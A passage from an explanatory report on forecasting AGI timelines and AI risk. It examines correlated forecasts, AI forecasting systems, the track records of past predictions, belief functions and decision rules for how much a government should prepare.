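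The side with more arguments may still be right. Biologists can answer every common creationist objection because they study evolution for a living, and they are right. But having an answer to every objection is weak evidence of being right, since defenders of false doctrines often have one too. Better evidence would be what capable people with no stake in the matter conclude after studying both sides for a long time. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration came fairly close to this test, and its sceptics hardly changed their views, but they had not started out neutral.

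The selection can also favour sceptics. A newsletter for readers who think AI is overhyped will attract writers who argue against short timelines, and someone who reads only that newsletter will have the opposite bias.

### Whether AI forecasters add a source

AI forecasting systems might seem to avoid this problem, since they have no careers to protect. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two of them for the chance that respiratory infections in America will fall by half by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave 7%, its competitor Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

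In a recent Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions, humans took the top two places and Preseen's system came third. Luck matters a lot in a tournament that short, and partway through the next one Preseen had dropped to 40th. Alexander concludes that the best humans and the best systems are too close to tell apart.

A second forecaster that is as accurate as the first adds little if it makes the same mistakes. If the errors of a human and an AI system have a correlation of 0.9, the two together count as about 1.05 independent sources, compared with about 1.7 if the correlation is 0.2. The tournament rankings don't show which correlation is closer to the true one.

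The way companies build these systems suggests that their forecasts are highly correlated. Companies usually take a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude and add a program that guides it through a long research process. FutureSearch's answer about infections cited 212 sources, many of which a diligent human might also have found. Competing systems can use the same underlying model, in which case their agreement is partly a result of sharing that model.

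Developers train AI models on large amounts of public text, including text from the dispute about AI, so the models have probably absorbed the same selection of arguments as human readers. Four leading models gave a median chance of catastrophe more than twice that of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, so they were evidently not just repeating the experts. But the models could give a higher number because they reason better, or because worried people write more about AI.

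Alexander's doubts about unusual long-range questions came up when he asked both systems about a treaty between America and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. He didn't accept these estimates, partly because AI experts have sometimes predicted AI better than superforecasters have, though he admits it looks bad to reject the systems the first time their forecasts conflict with his views.

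Researchers could test how much an AI forecaster depends on METR's results by running it twice, once with those results blocked from its searches, and comparing the dates it predicts. They couldn't do this with a person who has already seen METR's graph, because the person can't forget it. The AI system might still have learned older METR results in training, so the comparison would probably understate how much it depends on them.

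### One survey, two dates

A single source can also give inconsistent forecasts. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the automation of every occupation. In the survey the group released in September 2026, the dates were 2042 and 2098, so the gap has narrowed only from 69 years to 56.

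Every occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation. The date given for occupations should therefore be no later than the date given for tasks. Some respondents may have thought about when employers would replace people, which takes longer. Others may have pictured a particular job, such as a nurse's, and found it harder to imagine a machine doing all of it than to accept a general statement about tasks.

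A large sample doesn't remove an error that comes from the question's wording. If the wording gives the respondents' errors a correlation of 0.1, the average of 1,580 answers is only about as accurate as the average of ten independent ones.

The expert panel's median of 2050 is eight years after the survey's 2042 date and 48 years before its 2098 date, so someone can present the survey as confirming or contradicting the panel by choosing which date to quote. The panel's definition of AGI covers both occupations and the tasks within them, so it doesn't clearly match either of the survey's questions.

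The philosopher Jacob Stegenga argued in 2009 that evidence from different methods often conflicts, and that appealing to agreement doesn't help when it does. Averaging the survey's two dates would give 2070, which hardly anyone has a reason to believe. Some researchers combine conflicting expert opinions using belief functions, which can leave part of the belief uncommitted, but they still have to decide how reliable each source is. For the survey, it would help more to ask the same people both questions, show them the inconsistency and see which answer they change.

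### What a test of independence would need

Forecasters could list the data behind each input and then change one item at a time. If they doubled METR's doubling time and three forecasts all moved later by several years, those forecasts would not be independent, because they share METR's estimate. Cotra gave readers tools for changing her inputs in a similar way. Modellers can run this test without waiting for any forecasting question to resolve, but it would miss a shared belief that nobody had listed.

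To measure the correlation between sources, researchers need many resolved questions on which the sources forecast exactly the same event, and each forecaster has to commit to an answer before seeing the others'. Fifty questions, about as many as in one Metaculus Cup, would give only a rough estimate. If the measured correlation were 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.39 to 0.75, and five sources would be equivalent to between 1.25 and two independent ones.

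Even a precise measurement of the correlation between forecasters' errors would cover only short-range questions, and the correlation is probably higher for AGI. Much of the error in predicting next month's test scores comes from details that each forecaster judges differently. A forecast for 2040 depends more on broad assumptions, such as whether investors will keep paying for larger data centres. Forecasters who make different mistakes about the test scores could all be wrong about investment.

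## How forecasts about AI have turned out so far

Nobody can check a predicted date for AGI yet, but many shorter-range forecasts about AI have passed their deadlines. Their results give some evidence of whether to trust a simple rule or a pool of opinions. Researchers have compared simple and complex methods far more often outside AI, mostly on business and economic data.

### Simple and complex methods outside AI

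Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, collected 97 comparisons from 32 papers between a simpler and a more complex method of forecasting the same thing. The simpler method was more accurate, or about as accurate, in 81 of them. In the 25 papers that gave the size of the difference, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average. Green and Armstrong present this as a test of Occam's razor in *Importance of Simple Forecasting Methods*, in Wharton Magazine.

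Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it, however many variables it has. One of their successes is a model of American presidential elections that gives equal weight to 27 variables from nine established models. Its errors were 48% smaller than those of a typical one of the nine. Someone who preferred the explanation with the fewest causes would have chosen a less accurate model.

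Green and Armstrong describe their assessments as crude and don't claim that their review is comprehensive. The results behind its average also vary widely. In a forecasting competition published in 1982, the two simplest suitable methods had errors 34% smaller than those of the complex methods. In a later competition in the same series, published in 2000, the simple methods' advantage was barely 1%. Green and Armstrong think contestants had learned by then that simple methods are hard to beat, and had started using them. The 1982 forecasts covered at most 18 months ahead, so they are weak evidence about which methods work for forecasts about 2050.

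Even someone who accepts the review has to decide which simple method to use for AI. Some of the successful methods predict no change at all. Others *damp* the trend, so that growth shrinks by a fixed proportion in each period. Total growth after n periods is then

g × (φ + φ² + … + φⁿ)

where g is the latest growth per period and φ is the share of its growth that the trend keeps from one period to the next. Take a time horizon of 12 hours that has been doubling every 89 days. Without damping (φ = 1), it reaches a working month of 167 hours in 11 months. With φ at 0.9 it takes 15 months, and with φ at 0.8 more than three years. With φ at 0.7 it levels off at about 60 hours and never gets there. All four forecasts are easy to understand, so Green and Armstrong's definition doesn't help to choose between them.

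Two of the more elaborate forecasts about AI, Cotra's biological anchors and the sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data, predicted too little progress. Their complexity may not be the reason, since Cotra's main mistake was in estimating a growth rate that a simpler model would also have had to estimate.

### What forecasting panels expected

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is one of the largest tests of pooled judgement about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions in four stages over four months in 2022, with incentives to give reasons that would help other participants forecast better. They stopped updating their answers at the end of October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

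The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that were answered first. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results in AI.

| Result | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
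| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on improvements in language models, so it is safer to treat them as one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio between 2 and 4.

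People who expected fast progress did badly on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts were more optimistic about technology in both fields, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

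The median of everyone's answers was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. But the institute found no evidence that the pooled forecasts beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. The questions suited the algorithm, because many were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. For questions like these, the tournament results are no reason to prefer pooled opinion to a simple rule. The tournament also doesn't test triangulation as epidemiologists practise it, because the participants' opinions are all one kind of source.

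Results also depend on which forecasters are asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an experiment that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus were the best calibrated. MATH was a benchmark in both this experiment and the tournament, so treating their results as two separate surprises partly double-counts the same one.

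The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel underestimated AI progress on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. In a survey in November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%. The model reached the level predicted for 2030 before the survey could be properly analysed.

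The gap is less impressive than it looks because the set had only 15 problems, so 33% is just five of them. A reader pointed out that four earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total solved by AI. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 about one time in twenty. The chance that at least one model gets that lucky is higher when several companies' models try.

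The panel's year-end forecast of METR's 80% time horizon is easier to interpret, and a new model almost reached it in May. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened that survey on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. That implies a doubling every 216 days, slightly slower than METR's long-run rate of 196 days. At METR's faster rate of 89 days, the record would end the year near 11 hours. (Both of METR's rates are for the 50% horizon.) In effect, the experts extended the older trend, and applying a simple rule to more recent data would have done better.

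The median superforecaster expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2028, while the median expert expected it in 2030. The superforecasters had been the more cautious group about AI in 2022, but that bias may no longer apply, so adjusting their 2026 forecasts for it could be a mistake.

Forecasts for 2025 also show that people don't always underestimate progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters overestimated progress, though not by enough to justify a large change in their views as a group. Cotra scored her own forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found that she had predicted too much progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she made her forecast.

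### Grading a scenario

A detailed story such as *AI 2027* is harder to score than a single number, since some details will almost certainly be wrong even if the main events happen. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) therefore compares the pace of events with the pace in the scenario. Progress on the measurable quantities was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August the project thought the pace was between 70% and 90%.

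A measured pace of progress can be misleading if the forecast had the wrong starting point. Suppose a scenario predicts that a quantity will double from 10 to 20 in a year, but the true starting value was 5. If the quantity then doubles to 10, it has grown as fast as predicted, but someone measuring from the scenario's original 10 will record no progress.

Coding uplift received a grade of only 17%. A member of the AI Futures Project explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had revised its estimate of the level of uplift, not its rate of growth. *AI 2027* came out before METR released its study showing that AI slowed some programmers down. According to a reply on the project's blog, uplift in late 2025 was about where the team had thought it was at the beginning of that year. Revenue, by contrast, was running ahead of the scenario.

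The authors graded their own work, and some of the results they graded were their own estimates. Kokotajlo then used the pace as evidence when he updated his forecast. The grade could still be right, but it isn't an independent source. A commenter asked a ChatGPT model for an estimate and got 70%, which adds little if the model had access to the published grade or relied on the same data.

People outside the project have checked individual predictions. *AI 2027* predicted that coding agents would score 85% in mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that the best score was 82% at the end of September and called this remarkably close. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* argues that agents as a whole have fallen behind, partly because another benchmark, OSWorld, probably has serious grading problems. In a reply to that post,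 the team gave medians between roughly 2028 and 2033. Progress slower than the scenario's pace therefore counts against the scenario's dates more than against the team's own forecasts.

An outsider has also graded *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that openly available models would fade. The grader stated in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to adjust the grades later. But an "on track" rating is itself a forecast, because the trend could still stop before the end of 2027.

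### Predictions of what AI would do

Some of the worst forecasts about AI came from founders of the field. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do. Two years earlier, he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, 29 years after their deadline.

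Russell and Norvig used a trend line to predict the correct year, but their task was easier because they published the forecast in 1995, only two years ahead. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat this success as an exception in a mostly poor record, perhaps because most forecasters chose vaguer targets.

Insiders have recently made similar mistakes over much shorter periods. *2025 in AI predictions* grades twelve public predictions about that year. One came true, one came partly true, and nine of the other ten overestimated AI. Elon Musk wrote in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The grader marked this as false "in the relevant sense" because counting lines of code isn't a useful measure.

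The only prediction to come true in full was from Gary Marcus, who said that no AI system would complete more than four of a list of difficult tasks by the end of 2025. The sample is too small to show that sceptics forecast better, and the grader chose the predictions for convenience. The grader also admits that people who expect little to happen in the coming year rarely make notable predictions about it.

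Revenue is an important exception to the pattern of overestimated effects. Cotra, who overestimated how well AI would do on tests in 2025, predicted that the leading AI companies' annualised revenue would reach about $17 billion that December, but it reached about $30.5 billion. Part of her error may have come from the survey she was answering, which gave the starting figure as $4.5 billion when the true one was perhaps $6.4 billion. Applying her growth rate to the higher figure gives about $24 billion, which is still too low.

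Some predictions for 2026 are already proving hard to judge because their terms are ambiguous. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, expected models to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by the middle of the year. METR's estimate of the 50% horizon passed eight hours in February, but the best 80% horizon in May was about three hours. Whether he was right depends on how reliable the work has to be, and on whether a task that takes a person eight hours counts as a day's work for a model that finishes it much sooner.

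Anthropic predicted that AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research credits the company for making a prediction at all, but wishes it had also made intermediate ones that people could check earlier.

Cotra's own forecasts for 2026 come closer to this. She listed five things that she was about 80% sure AI would be able to do by 31 December, such as solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. She listed five more that she was about 80% sure it still couldn't do, such as writing a paper from scratch that a top mathematics journal could publish. She expected to get about four of each five right. Even if her 80% is accurate and the tasks are independent, she has a 26% chance of getting three or fewer right on any one list. One year's results will therefore be weak evidence of how well calibrated she is.

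### From test scores to AGI

If accurate forecasters agreed about the danger from AI, their view would deserve extra weight. To look for such agreement, the Forecasting Research Institute divided participants in the persuasion tournament into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions. Accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of any long-term risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters also had little effect on each other's views, despite having four months to learn from one another.

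Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, so a modest relationship could be hard to see among the rest. On the AI questions alone, the AI experts would score better because they expected more progress. They were also more worried, but someone can correctly predict a mathematics score and still be wrong about whether AI will kill anyone.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in favour of the experts, but if it doesn't, the ratio will be only 1.09 in favour of the superforecasters, because both groups thought that outcome was much more likely.

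Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025. But someone may expect scores to rise quickly and still expect AGI to arrive late, because they think high scores are a poor guide to what AI can do at work. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs.

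The same doubt may have affected forecasters on Metaculus, where the median date for the first general AI system moved from about 2031 to about 2033 during 2025, although benchmark scores kept rising. Forecasters may have decided that the tests measure less than they had thought, or scores may have risen more slowly than they expected. The shift fits either explanation, and neither date has been tested yet.

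The expert panel would have the same difficulty learning from its mistakes. In spring 2026, its median dates were 2030 for an 80% horizon of eight hours, about four years away, and 2050 for AGI, about 24 years away. If AI reaches the eight-hour mark in spring 2027, as it would even at METR's slower rate, an expert who thinks only that first stage went faster than expected would subtract three years and expect AGI in 2047. An expert who thinks all progress to AGI will take a quarter of the forecast time would expect it in 2032. No forecast resolved so far shows which correction is right.

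## Reasoning and deciding without a single probability

A government that has to decide this year how much to prepare for AGI can't wait to learn whether 2032 or 2047 is the better forecast. It may not need to know, or even to settle on a probability. It can work out which forecasts the evidence leaves open, then look for a plan that would be acceptable under most of them.

### What a survey leaves open

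Dominitz and Manski begin by asking what follows from incomplete data if we assume nothing about the missing part. Suppose 15% of the people invited to a survey answer it, and half of those who answer expect AGI by a certain date. If nobody in the silent 85% agrees with them, 7.5% of all those invited expect AGI by then. If everyone in the silent group agrees, the share is 92.5%. With r as the response rate and s as the share among respondents, the true share lies between

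r × s and r × s + (1 − r)

The gap between the two ends is always 1 − r, the share of people who didn't answer.

AI Impacts' 2023 survey had this response rate, with 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, or 15%. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues explain that they averaged individual forecasts to get the survey's date of 2047 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. That is the year by which respondents' average probability reaches 50%. The same formula works for averages of probabilities, so the average for 2047 across everyone invited could be anything from 7.5% to 92.5%.

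The next survey had a response rate of only about 10%. Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Without further assumptions, the share of all invited researchers who hold that view is between 5% and 95%. (This is still only a range for what researchers believe. If every one of them had answered, they could all be wrong.)

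Sometimes we can safely assume that the researchers who didn't answer would have answered like those who did, which gives a single number. In 2023, AI Impacts put some questions only to randomly chosen participants, so the rest would probably have given similar answers. But researchers chose whether to reply to the invitation, so those who didn't may have had different views. Grace and colleagues found that most groups replied at similar rates, which is reassuring only about the characteristics they could compare.

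The statistician Donald Rubin argued in 1977 that the assumption becomes more believable as a survey records more background information. Manski denies that this is generally true. Two researchers with the same age, country and job may differ in how much they worry about AI, and the more worried one may be more likely to reply.

Dominitz and Manski prefer a weaker assumption that limits how much the two groups differ. If the share among the silent researchers is within 20 percentage points of 51%, the share among all of them is between 33% and 69%. If it is within 10 points, the range is 42% to 60%. Stronger assumptions give narrower conclusions that are harder to believe, a trade-off Manski calls the *law of decreasing credibility*.

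Someone still has to justify the 20 points. Pollsters might do so by following up people who didn't respond and by comparing polls with election results. AI Impacts has no election results to compare its survey with, but it could follow up a random sample of the researchers who didn't respond. If 80% of that sample answered, the share of the population it knows nothing about would shrink from 90% to 18%, apart from sampling error.

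### Too few possibilities or too many

In decision theory, the *state space* is the set of possible situations that a decision maker takes seriously. Dominitz and Manski warn against making it too small by relying on a strong belief that has no credible basis (*incredible certitude*), or too large by ignoring credible information (*nihilism*).

A minister who plans only for AGI before 2030 risks the first error, as does one who plans only for AGI after 2050. Each will think the other's preparations are a waste of money. A nihilist might refuse to rule out that AI stopped improving in 2024, although METR has measured large gains since then. She would then have to consider plans that are better only if AI did stop improving, which the evidence has ruled out.

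Reporting a range as wide as 5% to 95% isn't nihilistic in itself. Dominitz and Manski think it is reasonable to assume nothing about missing data when you have little idea why they are missing. Reporting that range would become nihilistic if AI Impacts did the follow-up study and then ignored its results.

They admit that telling people to choose a "realistic" state space doesn't help much, because people still have to decide what counts as realistic. Probabilities don't solve this either. If you add a possibility you had overlooked and give it some probability, the others have to lose some, since the total must remain 1. So a high probability for everything on your original list may only mean that you hadn't thought of anything else.

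### Separating evidence from ignorance

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Lohn recommends two further measures from a theory that the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim. *Plausibility* is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against the claim.

Lohn's die has one star, two blank sides and three hidden sides, so the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6 and the Plausibility is 4/6. He writes the evidence as a *confidence triplet*, three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

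If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone, the Belief in the accused's guilt is 80%. The other 20% is counted as ignorance, not as evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness may still have accused the right person.

Lohn converts a triplet into a probability with

p = C / (C + N)

which gives 1/3 for the die. Ignorance doesn't appear in the formula, so an expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] and one with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give catastrophe a 25% chance. The first thinks she has all the relevant evidence, and the second thinks he has almost none.

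The reverse can happen too. Lohn invents triplets for the sceptical and concerned forecasters whose estimates of catastrophe were 250 times apart:

| Group | Evidence for catastrophe (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |

With these numbers, the groups would agree exactly on how strong the case for catastrophe is but disagree about how strong the case against it is and how much they don't know. Discussing another argument for how AI might kill everyone would therefore not address their disagreement.

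Lohn doesn't claim that this describes the real groups. From the reasons the groups gave, he expects the concerned group to have more evidence for catastrophe and the sceptics to have more against. The second triplet is also doubtful because a 25% estimate based on so little evidence would be very unstable. Doubling the evidence against catastrophe, from 0.0015 to 0.003, would reduce it to 14%. The concerned group's estimate fell only slightly during its long exchange with the sceptics, so its members probably thought they had more evidence than that.

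The researchers asked only for probabilities, so nobody can recover the triplets now. Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This would take very little extra effort, and the answers could show where two experts disagree.

Plausibility is harder to use. Lohn expects that because so little is known about AI, its Plausibility will be alarmingly high, which might lead governments to act more aggressively. But any danger that nobody has studied has a Plausibility close to 1, so a government that set its budget by Plausibility alone would spend as much on a newly invented threat as on AI.

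### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another, on independent evidence, is 20% certain. An analyst must decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean before combining the two figures.

If they mean certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the analyst multiplies the experts' numbers. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and on no catastrophe with 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's certainty contradicts the other's. *Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief becomes 0.03 / 0.71 = 0.042. *Yager's rule* counts the conflict as ignorance, which leaves Belief at 0.03 and raises Plausibility to 0.32.

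The remaining 85% and 80% could also mean that the experts don't know. Then neither has any evidence against catastrophe, and the combined Belief rises to 0.32. Lohn also considers an analyst who thinks the experts' evidence does point against catastrophe, but trusts each expert only 30%.

| What the experts' remaining percentages mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
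| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but the analyst trusts each expert only 30% | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The same | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |

The same two answers, 15% and 20%, can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32. This is a good reason to ask experts what they mean, and it shows that the analyst's choices can matter more than the experts' answers.

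Dempster's rule combines 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either. This is the same answer that Bayes' rule gives here for someone who starts at 50%, much as Alexander recommends for total uncertainty. From 50%, both experts' estimates count as evidence against catastrophe. But if both experts started at 10%, and each then found independent evidence that raised the estimate, to 15% and 20%, Bayes' rule would combine their evidence to give 28%. The right combined estimate therefore depends on the starting point, even though Dempster's rule leaves it out of the calculation.

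Dempster's and Yager's rules are also unsuitable for experts who have read the same articles, as many AI forecasters have. Lohn instead recommends *logarithmic pooling*, which works roughly like averaging. If the analyst trusts each expert 30%, the experts' separate Beliefs are 0.045 and 0.06, and pooling them gives 0.052.

Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give very different results, that no rule is always the right one, and that some results are paradoxical. In a famous example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives 1% to a brain tumour, while another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives 1% to a tumour. Dempster's rule discards the conflict between them and treats the tumour as certain, because it is the only diagnosis on which they overlap. Yager's rule assigns almost all of the belief to ignorance, which is much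 more sensible but gives little help with the diagnosis.

Experts would also still be guessing if asked for Belief and Plausibility, and they might guess less accurately, because analysts have had more practice with probabilities. Lohn's main aim is to help people think and communicate about risk more clearly, and the two extra questions can do that even if nobody applies the combination rules.

### Holding a range of credences

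An agnostic can also hold a range of credences, such as 10% to 50%. DiGiovanni (2025) takes this approach to an extreme in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. He writes for *impartial altruists*, people who want to do the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live.

DiGiovanni argues that impartial altruists can't even conceive of many of the futures that matter, let alone know which one will happen. They therefore can't calculate an ordinary expected value, which requires a list of outcomes. They could try to guess how the missing futures would change the total, but he doesn't think their intuitions are precise enough. The expected value of a strategy is then a range, and he thinks these ranges are too wide for us to say which of two strategies is better overall. He concludes that impartial altruists should suspend judgement.

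This argument concerns the total consequences of an action over the whole future. It is much less convincing for a narrower question, such as whether a government will regret having no emergency plan if AGI arrives in 2030. People can list the main outcomes of that decision reasonably well, and they have measurements and forecasts that bear on when AGI might arrive.

A range of probabilities also requires arbitrary precision. Someone may refuse to say 30% because she has no reason to prefer it to 31%, but she also has no reason to start her range at 10% rather than 11%. Making the range wider doesn't help, because she still has to choose the ends of any range narrower than 0 to 100%.

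The more practical objection to suspending judgement is that people still have to choose what to do. A government can suspend judgement about whether preparing for AGI is better than not preparing, but by the end of the year it will either have spent the money or not. It needs another reason to prefer one option, or a rule for choosing when its probabilities don't give an answer.

### How much to prepare

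In an invented example, a government can prepare heavily, moderately or not at all for AGI, which may come soon or late. The table gives the total loss in each case, including the cost of preparation.

| Plan | Loss if AGI comes soon | Loss if AGI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy preparation | 30 | 30 |
| Moderate preparation | 45 | 10 |
| None | 100 | 0 |

A plan is *dominated* if another is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. Almost everyone agrees that you should discard dominated plans, but none of these three is dominated. Dominitz and Manski think there are several reasonable rules for choosing among the remaining plans, and that no single one is best.

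The statistician Abraham Wald studied *maximin*, the rule of choosing the plan whose worst case is least bad. The worst losses here are 30, 45 and 100, so under maximin the government should prepare heavily, which limits its loss to 30. Maximin doesn't use probabilities, so the advice would be the same even if the chance of AGI coming soon were one in a million.

Leonard Savage, another statistician, thought this was too pessimistic, and in 1951 he proposed *minimax regret* instead. The regret of a plan is how much more it loses than the best plan for what actually happened. If AGI comes soon, the best plan loses 30, so the regrets are 0 for heavy preparation, 15 for moderate and 70 for none. If it comes late, they are 30, 10 and 0. Moderate preparation has the smallest maximum regret, 15, compared with 30 for heavy preparation and 70 for none, so under this rule the government should prepare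 moderately.

Manski finds this rule appealing because it limits how far a decision can fall short of the best one. But, strangely, adding a plan that the government would reject can change its choice among the other plans. Suppose someone proposes a fourth plan, halting AI development, with a loss of 5 if AGI would have come soon and 60 if it would have come late. The halt's largest regret is 60, so the government won't choose it. But the halt would have been the best plan if AGI were coming soon, so the regret of moderate preparation in that case rises from 15 to 40. Heavy preparation still has a largest regret of 30, so it replaces moderate preparation as the best choice under the rule.

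Someone who is willing to use a probability can choose the plan with the lowest expected loss. If p is the chance that AGI comes soon, the expected losses are

heavy: 30

moderate: 45p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 35p

none: 100p

Moderate preparation is better than none if p is above 10/65 (about 15%) and better than heavy preparation if p is below 20/35 (about 57%). Two people who put the chance at 20% and 50% would therefore both favor moderate preparation, so they can make this decision without settling their disagreement.

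This covers much of the real disagreement about dates, though not all of it. Suppose "soon" means by 2039. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel implies a chance of 20%, which supports moderate preparation. Alexander gives a 50% chance by 2034 and 75% by 2045, so his figure for 2039 could be on either side of 57%. (He and the panel also define AGI differently.) Even if he thought the chance was 65%, moderate preparation would have an expected loss of about 33, compared with 30 for heavy preparation, so he could accept moderate preparation without giving up much.

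Better information could still be very valuable. At a probability of 40%, moderate preparation has an expected loss of 24. A government that knew in advance whether AGI would come soon would prepare heavily if it would and not at all if it wouldn't, for an expected loss of only 12. Research that moves the estimate from 20% to 50% is worth nothing to this government, but research that moves it to 90% or 5% would change what it does.

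People who hold a range of credences can use the same calculation. Under a rule called *maximality*, a plan is permissible unless some other plan is better at every probability in the range. For a range of 10% to 50%, this excludes heavy preparation, because moderate preparation is always better. It doesn't exclude making no preparations, which is better than moderate preparation if the probability is below about 15%. The rule therefore permits both moderate preparation and none, and gives the government no way to choose between them.

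Moderate preparation does better over seven eighths of the range, but the agnostic can reasonably doubt that this is a reason to prefer it. Measuring how much of the range supports a plan treats every probability in it as equally important, which the agnostic chose a range to avoid. The post *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* is an attempt to compare how well justified each option is in such cases, but one commenter doubts that the range contains any useful information beyond what all its members agree on.

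Philosophers have proposed other ways to guide people when there is no fact about what they ought to do. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams sorts the options into three categories and identifies the best version of each. For a government, the simplest approach may be to use maximality to exclude bad plans and then minimax regret to choose between the remaining two, which selects moderate preparation.

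### Plans that work in many scenarios

All of these answers depend on the losses in the table. Suppose the loss from having no preparation when AGI comes soon were 1,000 instead of 100, because some people would never recover, and moderate preparation would reduce it only to 300. Moderate preparation would then have the lowest expected loss only for probabilities between about 1.4% and 6.9%. The government should prepare heavily at either 20% or 50%, and minimax regret gives the same answer. The larger losses therefore change the decision, but the dispute about dates still doesn't affect it.

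Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed *robust decision making* for situations in which people can't agree on such numbers. Analysts usually try to agree on assumptions before working out the best plan. In robust decision making, they start with a proposed plan and test it in hundreds or thousands of scenarios that vary the probabilities, the losses and the model. They look for the conditions under which the plan fails, revise it to do better there, and test it again. People who disagree about the future may still be able to agree on a plan that holds up in these tests.

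In the original example, analysts might test moderate preparation by raising the loss it is assumed to incur if AGI comes soon. Under minimax regret, it remains the best plan until that loss rises from 45 to 60. So the government only needs to know whether moderate preparation would keep the loss below 60, which may be easier to investigate than the date of AGI.

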